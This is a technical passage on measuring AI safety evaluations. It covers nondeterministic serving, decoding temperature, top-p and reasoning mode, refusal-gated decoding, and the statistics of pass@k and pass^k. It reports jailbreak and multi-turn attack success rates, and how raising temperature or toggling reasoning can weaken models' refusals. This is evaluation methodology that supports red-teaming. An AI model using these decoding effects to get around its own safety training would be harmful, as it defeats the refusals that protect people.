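Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of GPU type (two), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16 keeps 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23.

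The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
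| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

FP32 removed nearly all of the variation, and FP16 usually reduced it. The two DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, varied most. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, and their top two tokens were often close in probability, so their outputs had many more chances to diverge. The standard deviation of the first model's response length in BF16 averaged about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem.

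None of these benchmarks tests safety. Short refusals may well vary less than these figures suggest, because they have few tokens at which repeated runs could diverge. This may not be true of a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before deciding whether to refuse.

When there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times at a temperature above zero and reporting error bars. They advise anyone who relies on a single greedy run to use FP32, and they also offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

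### What repeatable serving costs

The other remedy is to always add the numbers in the same order. This makes responses slower, because a kernel can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In the original Thinking Machines Lab test, 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for the widely used serving program SGLang. SGLang's main rival, vLLM, also has one.

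Estimates from 2026 vary widely on how much deterministic serving slows responses. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. This slowdown may be why, as of January, operators mostly reserved deterministic serving for debugging and verification. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency, using custom kernels on one generation of Nvidia chips.

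In August, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. With a batch of 32 requests, generating one more token for each request took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Their own system, which also makes outputs repeatable, took 32.6 milliseconds, about two thirds longer than the standard kernels. It keeps most of those kernels but processes each prompt alone, then fills every later batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size so that the order of the sums never changes.

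The deterministic modes don't always produce identical results, either. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request, and both can change the arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied all of these conditions and checked whether the scores stayed identical to the last bit. The table pools their 784 comparisons for each model. Where it gives two figures, each is for a different attention kernel.

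| Serving program | Identical scores, Llama 3.1 8B | Identical scores, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% and 100% | 27% and 57% |
| SGLang, default | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% and 51% | 37% and 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, so these percentages overstate the effect on responses. They still show that a tester can't assume repeatability just because a deterministic mode is on. Vosti comes with a computer-checked proof that batching and stored results don't change the scores, given some assumptions about the chip and its software. It is slower than both the default modes and SGLang's deterministic modes.

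These guarantees hold only for one fixed setup. Neither Vosti nor CoRun ensures the same answer on a different type of GPU or in a different number format, so two laboratories can each have a perfectly repeatable system and still get different answers. People who test a model through a company's service usually have even less control. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed normally can't remove variation that comes from the company's servers.

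### Reproducible and representative

A test is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, and representative if its results match what users will encounter. Deterministic serving helps make a test reproducible, but not representative. Getting the same greedy response 1,000 times shows only one of the responses that users could get when they sample from the model.

The greedy response can even have a different label from most sampled responses. In a hypothetical example, a model starts its response with "Here" with probability 0.55, and 60% of those responses are harmful. All other responses start with "Sorry" and are safe. Greedy decoding picks "Here" and then the more likely, harmful continuation, so the test records a failure every time, although only 33% of sampled responses are harmful (0.55 × 0.6). If the labels were swapped, the greedy response would always be safe, but 67%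 of sampled responses would be harmful.

Reproducible tests are still useful. A developer who changes a model's software and sees a different response needs to know whether the change caused it. Someone investigating a harmful response needs to be able to reproduce it, whatever the server load was at the time. Auditors need reproducibility too. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that outsiders can't audit a huge model by reading it and can only check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs, though that argument mainly concerns how developers build models. But reproducibility doesn't make a system good. Qin and colleagues note that a program that returned the same meaningless token every time would be perfectly deterministic.

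In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) accept determinism for debugging, regression tests and forensic work, but argue against it as the default for evaluation. They prefer distributional reproducibility, where repeated tests give the same rates even if individual responses differ. They are right that a greedy test records zero risk for any prompt whose greedy response is safe, as in the example with the labels swapped.

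The paper's evidence is much weaker than its argument. It compares one greedy response per prompt with eight sampled ones, counting an attack as successful if any of the eight is harmful. The success rate rises from 6% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3% to 28% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and from 60% to 75% for Phi-2, an older small model. But the caption to these results refers to "our simulations", so they may not be measurements of real models.

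Even if the figures are accurate, the comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts. If every prompt had a 4.7% failure rate per attempt, eight attempts would produce at least one failure 32% of the time, and 4.7% is below Llama's greedy rate of 6%. Joshi and colleagues say many models have a success rate near zero when only one response is sampled. So the figures don't show that greedy decoding understates the risk of one ordinary response.

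They also treat deterministic inference and greedy decoding as the same thing, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Under the definition Qin and colleagues use, a deterministic system must give the same response whenever the prompt and the starting state of the random number generator are the same, so it can still sample. A tester could draw 100 responses at the temperature people actually use, record the seed for each, and estimate the failure rate from them. If one of the 100 were harmful, anyone with the same setup could replay it, but they would need new seeds to learn more about the failure rate.

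## How temperature and other decoding settings change safety results

A tester who samples responses has to choose a temperature, and a higher temperature can make a model look either more or less safe. Published experiments disagree about the overall effect, and a toy model with two tokens explains a good part of the disagreement.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with one of two tokens, "refuse" or "comply", and the rest of the response follows from that choice. If the score of "refuse" is higher by m, the softmax formula reduces to

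P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(m / T))

The table gives this probability for four values of m. When m is negative, "comply" leads.

| Lead of "refuse" (m) | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| −0.1 | 100% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 51.2% |
| −3 | 100% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 81.8% |

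A higher temperature moves every prompt closer to an even split between refusals and failures. The model therefore fails more often on the prompts in the top row, which it usually refuses, and refuses more of those in the bottom row, where it usually fails.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, however small its lead. With greedy decoding, the model refuses every time in both of the first two rows, so the test gives the same result for both prompts. At temperature 1, however, the model fails on the second prompt ten times as often as on the first.

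Temperature matters most when "refuse" has a moderate lead. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 11.7 percentage points to the failure rate if the lead is 3. It adds only 3.3 points if the lead is 0.1, because the responses are already split almost evenly, and 0.1 points if the lead is 10, because the model still refuses almost every time.

The effect of temperature on a benchmark's average failure rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the logit for "refuse" is 3 higher than the logit for "comply" on 90 of 100 prompts, and 3 lower on the other ten. The average failure rate is 10% with greedy decoding, 13.8% at temperature 1 and 19.5% at temperature 1.5. If the proportions are reversed, the rate falls from 90% to 86.2% and then 80.5%. With 50 prompts of each kind, it is 50% at every temperature, even though the response to each prompt becomes less predictable as temperature rises.

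### Later tokens, top-p and gibberish

In practice, a model can also switch from refusing to complying after the first token. Suppose a response has 20 points where this could happen, and at each one the refusing token's logit is 5 higher than the complying token's. The chance of switching at least once is 13% at temperature 1 and 50% at 1.5. Temperature could therefore have a larger effect on long responses, including those of models that reason for thousands of tokens.

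A model can change its usual refusal wording and still refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 43% of sampled responses differed from the greedy one within the first four tokens. Almost half of those still opened with a familiar refusal phrase, and others refused in less familiar words.

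The effect of top-p depends on temperature, because software usually applies the temperature before the top-p threshold. If the logit for "refuse" is 3 higher than the logit for "comply", "refuse" has a probability of 95.3% at temperature 1, so a threshold of 0.95 removes "comply". Just above temperature 1.02, "refuse" drops below 95% and "comply" returns with a probability of about 5%. With a threshold of 0.8, "comply" is still excluded even at temperature 2. A paper that reports temperature but not top-p therefore omits a setting that can determine the result. Top-k has no such effect here, because any k of 2 or more keeps both tokens.

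The toy model also cannot produce nonsense. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They had to switch to a different rule for discarding unlikely tokens before they could study Llama's refusals.

When a high temperature produces gibberish, the measured failure rate depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure, as in Broadwater's study. If 20% of responses are gibberish, 8% are harmful, and the rest are refusals, the failure rate is 8% when only harmful content counts and 28% when everything except refusals counts.

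### What the experiments found

According to Howard and colleagues, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in a paper first posted in 2023 that changing decoding settings can be enough to disrupt the safety training of open models. In 2024 tests of Qwen and Llama 2 models, safety scores fell as temperature and top-p rose. However, the tests used only prompts that the models had answered safely under greedy decoding, so the scores could only fall or stay the same.

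In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the decoding settings of two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both models became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts for which every response was safe (normally five responses per prompt) fell from 30% to below 20% when the temperature reached 1.2. The paper's other repeated-sampling tests used sets of 50 or 60 prompts. If this one did too, the drop could be as small as six or seven prompts.

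The same paper also compares greedy decoding with each developer's default sampling settings for 12 reasoning models. By contrast, sampled responses in this comparison were safe more often than greedy ones for seven of the 12 models on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and for nine on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request. But the greedy runs used the full prompt sets and the sampled runs used small subsets, so the difference may be due to easier prompts in the subsets.

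In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to decide, before they start to reason, whether to refuse, a method they call PreSafe. In an appendix, they varied the decoding settings of two models trained this way. Harmful responses became more common as temperature, top-p or top-k increased, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, the rate rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. They did not run this test on the original models, so the results can't show whether those models have the same threshold.

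Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that raising the temperature did not consistently raise or lower the success rate of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. They tested five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, and different attacks were most successful at different temperatures. They conclude that papers need not report the model's temperature. That seems wrong, because 18 points is enough to change a reader's view of a model even if the ranking of attacks stays the same. It is also unclear how much of the change is due to temperature rather than chance, because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts and five runs of each attack, 18 points is only about twice the typical chance difference,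 and it was the largest of many differences.

Larsen's labels became less stable at higher temperatures, and the rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text that failed to engage with the request, and doesn't interpret the low rate as better safety. Partial answers had their own label, so some responses may also have moved from full to partial compliance without any increase in refusals.

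### Why the results differ

The toy model predicts that raising the temperature will do most harm to a model that refuses most prompts by moderate leads. The PreSafe models fit that description. At their normal settings they failed on 5% to 7% of StrongReject prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter one failed on 19% of WildJailbreak prompts. Leads are probably smaller on WildJailbreak, which would explain why the sharp rise appeared there. Top-p may have contributed too. Chen and colleagues normally used a threshold of 0.95. If they kept it while raising the temperature, then on any prompt where "refuse" led by about 2.4, top-p would have excluded "comply" until the temperature reached about 0.8.

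Monteuuis and colleagues, by contrast, tested prompts that had already produced a harmful response in their attack search, so "comply" was probably the most likely option, or nearly tied for it, on many of them. The toy model predicts small changes in both directions for such prompts, which is roughly what they found.

The SafeChain result is harder to explain by leads alone, because the 7-billion-parameter model was already failing on more than half of the prompts at its default settings. Part of the explanation may be that the only figure given in the paper is the share of prompts with only safe responses, which can fall even when the average share of safe responses doesn't. In the benchmark with 50 prompts of each kind, the share of prompts with five safe responses out of five falls from 50% with greedy decoding to 39% at temperature 1 and 27% at 1.5, while the average failure rate stays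 at 50%. It may also matter that Jiang and colleagues examine the reasoning as well as the final answer, so one harmful passage anywhere in a long text may make a response fail. But they report that the average share of safe responses fell too, so some of the effect is probably real.

The mild effect of top-p in both papers makes sense if they varied top-p at a temperature of 0.6, the default for these models. At that temperature, with a lead of 3, "comply" has a probability of only 0.7%, so removing it changes little.

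Howard and colleagues made the most useful measurements for separating these explanations. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful. Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times at each of three temperatures. Three grader models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a separate detector removed gibberish. The first two columns of figures below cover 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The last two give the share of all prompts the model refused under greedy decoding, including some harmless ones, that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

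| Model | Refusal rate, greedy | Refusal rate, T = 2 | Non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | Non-refusal in ten, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
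| Gemma 4 12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 6.8% | 14.5% |

The average refusal rate fell by less than 3 points for five of the seven models, even at temperature 2, which is higher than most people use. Qwen 3.8's rate fell by almost 10 points, though gibberish, which doesn't count as a refusal, may account for much of that. The last two columns look far worse, partly because ten attempts give ten chances of a non-refusal. They also leave out every prompt that the model answered under greedy decoding, including some that it became more likely to refuse. Gemma 4 E2B refused slightly more of the harmful requests in another benchmark, XSTest, at temperature 2 (85%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

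The prompts also differ from those in the other papers. Howard and colleagues took plain requests from WildJailbreak, while Jiang and Chen and their colleagues used its jailbreak prompts.

Temperature also changes how a model words its refusals, which can make a grader that only looks for known refusal phrases overcount failures. Howard and colleagues classified Qwen 2.5's responses to the harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. The share that opened with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, so such a grader would report a rise in failures from 27.5% to 52.7%. The three grader models' votes showed coherent non-refusals rising only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

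The grader models' vote may have slightly overcounted refusals. In a check of 50 responses, a majority of three human annotators disagreed with the vote on five, and in each case the graders had labeled the response a refusal while the human majority had not. The annotators were split on all five.

### Refusing first, sampling second

Some operators want high temperatures because they make stories and other open-ended writing more varied. Howard and colleagues propose a way to do this without losing refusals, called refusal-gated decoding:

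1. The server starts a response with greedy decoding and compares it, after each token, with a list of known refusal openings for that model.
2. If the text no longer matches any opening, the server discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text keeps matching, the server finishes the greedy response and returns it as the refusal.

Most answers to ordinary requests stop matching after a few tokens, so the check adds only 2% to 4% to the typical response time. Generating a full greedy response first would nearly double the response time. A variant that also reads the model's internal activations adds at most 0.5%. When the server does sample, the gate doesn't change the probabilities.

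At temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals seen under greedy decoding, ranging from 84% to 98% across models and benchmarks. The gate raised the average to 98.3%. It also reduced the share of greedily refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples, from 15–38% to 2–12%.

The gate prevents failures only on prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. In the toy model, it cuts the failure rate at temperature 1 from 47.5% to zero if "refuse" leads by 0.1, but leaves it at 52.5% if "comply" leads by 0.1. It also preserves mistaken refusals, which ordinary sampling sometimes turns into answers. On harmless requests, the gated models answered between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points less often than with ordinary sampling.

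The list of openings also misses some refusals. Of 8,512 greedy refusals across the seven models, 715 passed the gate to sampling in at least one run, usually because they began with a lecture or a change of subject instead of a stock phrase. The gate missed one in five of Qwen 2.5's greedy refusals, though most of the sampled responses to those prompts were still refusals.

Howard and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens and turned off the models' reasoning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about harmful content that appears late in a long answer, or about models that reason before deciding whether to refuse.

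### Reasoning mode is a setting too

Many models can answer with or without reasoning first, and users can often switch reasoning on or off as they would a decoding setting. Reasoning changes the text that the model continues, not the rule for choosing tokens, so it is not strictly a decoding setting. But it can affect safety results far more than temperature does.

Chen and colleagues tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with reasoning on and off, and each cell shows the two results in that order. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded, and the last gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

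| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9 / 3.1 | 79.6 / 24.8 | 50.0 / 19.3 |
| 8B | 32.3 / 3.6 | 71.1 / 27.0 | 40.0 / 14.0 |
| 14B | 53.7 / 0.5 | 66.8 / 14.5 | 56.7 / 21.1 |

Switching reasoning off made all three models much safer, but also much worse at mathematics, so many users would leave it on. Those users would learn almost nothing about the model they are using from a safety test run with reasoning off.

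Turning on reasoning can also make attacks less successful. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, tested 15 proprietary models with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation. The attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and 43.5% of the time with it. Cisco averaged about 97 conversations per model, and a gap of 45 percentage points is far too large for chance to explain.

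The length of the reasoning also affects safety, but the evidence conflicts on how. Chen and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens towards zero made attacks succeed less often. Jiang and colleagues also made their models safer by removing or shortening the reasoning. But lengthening it improved safety over the default too, when they made the models continue until they had tried to stop ten times or had written 10,000 tokens. They suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to identify and correct unsafe reasoning. If so, safety may first fall and then recover as reasoning gets longer, and a result at one length won't hold at another.

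### Which settings a test should use

The right decoding settings for a safety test depend on whose risk the test is meant to describe. Greedy decoding is a poor way to estimate a failure rate, because it picks the safe token whether that token's logit is 0.1 or 10 above the next highest.

The provider's default settings are the natural choice for testing what ordinary users will see, but they vary from model to model. Jiang and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 for its distilled versions, and 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20 for Alibaba's QwQ. Comparing all models at one temperature isn't necessarily fairer, because the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. If the gaps between one model's token scores are all twice as large as another's, its token probabilities at temperature 1 match the other's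 at 0.5.

The risk of deliberate misuse depends on the least safe setting a user can select, and the interface determines which settings are available. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose any temperature, top-p or top-k. Some hosted models don't let users change any of the three, so a tester can test only the provider's settings. If a service offers several reasoning modes, the test should cover each one. Cisco asks developers to document how temperature, reasoning mode and similar options affect safety, and says it knows of no public benchmark or model card that captures differences as large as the one it found for Grok.

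The decoding setting that carries the most risk depends on the prompt. If the model is most likely to comply, greedy decoding is the worst setting. If it is most likely to refuse, risk grows with temperature until the text starts to become incoherent. A tester therefore has to try several settings, but reporting the worst result tends to overstate the failure rate. Suppose a model's failure rate is 5% at all five settings tested, with 100 responses at each. The highest of the five measured rates will typically be 7% or 8% by chance. To avoid this bias, the tester can draw a new batch of responses at the setting that looked worst and report the failure rate from that batch alone.

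## Success in any of k attempts and success in all k attempts

Once a tester has labeled several responses to each prompt, all drawn with the same decoding settings, the tester has to combine the labels into a score. The tester can count the prompts on which at least one attempt had a certain outcome, or only those on which every attempt did, and these two counts can give opposite impressions of the same responses.

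Let p be the probability that one attempt has a given outcome, which may be a completed task or a failure. If the k attempts are independent, the probability that all of them have the outcome is p^k, the all-of-k rate. The probability that none of them has it is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the any-of-k rate. Both rates equal p when k = 1.

| p | Any of 5 | All of 5 | Any of 20 | All of 20 |
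|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.6% | under 0.01% | 64.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 96.9% | 3.1% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | over 99.99% | 77.4% | over 99.99% | 35.8% |

A benchmark's score is the average of these rates over its prompts, which usually differs from the rate for a prompt with the average p. In the earlier example of two sets of 100 harmful requests, both with an average p of 0.05, the any-of-10 rate is 40% if every request is equally likely to fail, but 5% if five requests always fail and the rest never do. The all-of-10 rate is practically zero in the first case and 5% in the second. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes each metric per task before averaging.

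### Where pass@k and pass^k come from

The any-of-k rate for useful tasks is usually called pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. They took the metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which are short automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

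Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests and discard the programs that fail, but not a company whose agent issues refunds, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone checks it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An attempt succeeded if it left the company's database in the one correct state and gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

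The gap remains large for newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time.

### Estimating the any-of-k rate

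The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly k responses per prompt and check whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. In their Codex paper, Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 responses per problem for values of k up to 100, and used all of them. We write c for the number of successes among n responses, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n.

1. There are C(n, k) different groups of k responses, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no success.
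2. Each group consists of k independent attempts, so the chance that it contains no success is (1 − p)^k.
3. The share of groups without a success, C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), is therefore equal to (1 − p)^k on average over many repetitions of the test.
4. Subtracting from one gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, and 126 of them leave out the one success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, here 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

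The shortcut's estimate is too low because it amounts to drawing five responses from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw. Some draws repeat a response, so five draws include only 4.1 different responses on average, while five new attempts would give five.

If p is 0.1, the true any-of-5 rate is 0.41, so the estimate of 0.41 is exactly right. But a tester doesn't know p, and the same p can produce other counts. The table shows both estimates for each count that ten attempts might give when p = 0.1.

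| Successes in 10 | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate | Estimate from c/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.98 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |
| Average over many tests | | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Both methods give zero in the third of tests that contain no success. The unbiased estimate is high enough in the other tests to be correct on average, but the shortcut's average is too low. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

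### Estimating the all-of-k rate

The same reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of pass^k. Of the C(n, k) groups of k attempts, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With n = 10, c = 8 and k = 8, only one of the 45 groups contains only successes, so the estimate is 2.2%. Substituting c/n for p in p^k gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%. For pass^k, this shortcut is too high on average because p^k curves upwards, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. If p is 0.8, the true rate is 16.8%, but the shortcut averages 28.7% over many tests of ten attempts.

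If c is smaller than k, the unbiased estimate is zero because no group of k attempts contains only successes. An agent that succeeds seven times in ten gets a pass^8 estimate of zero, although an agent with a p of 0.7 would succeed eight times in a row 5.8% of the time. The unbiased estimate uses the only formula based on the count of successes that is right on average for every p, even though a small positive number would look more sensible here. The estimate varies widely between tests. With p = 0.8 and ten attempts, the pass^8 estimate is zero in 32% of tests, 2.2% in 30%, 20% in 27% and 100% in 11%.

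Some researchers use the shortcut despite its bias, sometimes because the unbiased formulas don't work when k is larger than n. No unbiased formula can exist in that case, because the average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, whereas p^k has degree k. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use the shortcut as their baseline in this situation. With five attempts per question and k = 60, the shortcut was off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, across pass^60 and a summary of pass@1 to pass@60. They recommend the unbiased formula whenever n is at least k, and a fitted statistical model otherwise.

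The shortcut can also be more accurate on a single prompt. In the any-of-5 example, its root-mean-square error is 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the unbiased estimate. But averaging over 100 such prompts reduces the random error to about 0.03 and leaves the shortcut's bias of 0.06 unchanged. In the all-of-8 example, the shortcut has the larger root-mean-square error even on one prompt. The shortcut is therefore hard to justify for a benchmark average when n is at least k.

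### The standard error

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of both unbiased estimates. For pass^k on one prompt it is

variance = Σ w_r × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), with w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

The sum runs over r from 1 to k, and w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k share exactly r attempts. Groups that share attempts tend to give the same result, so averaging over thousands of overlapping groups removes much less noise than averaging over thousands of separate ones. For pass@k, the formula is the same with 1 − p in place of p. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Because p is unknown, the tester has to substitute c/n for it.

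Ten attempts at a single prompt give very imprecise estimates of both rates. In the two worked examples, the any-of-5 estimate of 50% has a standard error of 33 percentage points, and the all-of-8 estimate of 2.2% has a standard error of 30 percentage points.

A tester can calculate the standard error of an average over a fixed set of prompts by adding up the prompts' variances, taking the square root and dividing by the number of prompts. For a claim about a wider population of prompts, the tester also has to account for differences between prompts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the success rate. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

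When all n attempts have the same outcome, the estimated standard error is zero. This looks like certainty, which is particularly dangerous in safety testing. If a model refuses a harmful request ten times out of ten, its estimated any-of-5 failure rate is 0%, with a standard error of 0. But a model that fails 5% of the time per attempt would have a 60% chance of refusing all ten times, and its true any-of-5 failure rate is 22.6%.

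### Safe every time, or unsafe at least once

In a safety test, p is usually the failure rate. The probability that all k responses are safe is (1 − p)^k, which is one minus the probability that at least one is unsafe. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of giving 20 safe responses, and therefore a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20.

ASR@k is the any-of-k rate for attacks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) defines it for each prompt exactly as pass@k, with a successful jailbreak in place of a solved problem, and estimates it with the Codex formula. A high any-of-k rate means that trying again is likely to work, which is good for a useful task but bad for a harmful request.

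*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and supporting software four times. The chance of at least one compromise was 46.0% for one run, 51.0% for two, 53.4% for three and 55.0% for four. The agents were therefore safe in all four runs in 45% of combinations. These figures also imply that all four runs ended in a compromise in about 37% of combinations (4 × 46.0 − 6 × 51.0 + 4 × 53.4 − 55.0), and that only about 18% had mixed results. If every combination had the same 46% chance of compromise on each run, four runs would have produced at least one compromise 91% of the time.

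The two rates add up to one only if one counts safe responses and the other counts unsafe ones. Pass@k and pass^k both count successes, so they are not complements, although *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) describes them that way. For one of the paper's coding agents, pass@2 was 62.7% and pass^2 was 50.7%, which add up to 113.4%. (For k = 2, the sum is always twice the single-attempt rate, here 56.7%.) The complement of pass^k is the probability of at least one failed attempt.

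When k is large, the any-of-k rate can also hide progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on the business tasks of Li and colleagues. The success rate per attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. Similarly, safety training that cut a prompt's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.2 would prevent more than half of the failures ordinary users encounter, but would lower ASR@20 only from almost 100% to 98.8%.

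### Similar names for different rules

Jiang and colleagues score their SafeChain tests with three metrics whose names are easy to misread. They sample K responses to each prompt, usually five, and average each metric over the prompts.

| Metric | Score for one prompt | 5 of 5 safe | 4 of 5 safe | 3 of 5 safe | 2 of 5 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe@1 | share of responses that are safe | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
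| ConsSafe@K | 1 if at least K/2 are safe, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe@K | 1 if all K are safe, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safe@1 is an average over all K responses, although its name suggests a single-sample test. Safe@K requires all K responses to be safe, whereas pass@K requires only one success, a difference that Jiang and colleagues point out. ConsSafe@K is a vote in which a tie counts as safe, so a prompt that produced two unsafe responses out of four would get full marks.

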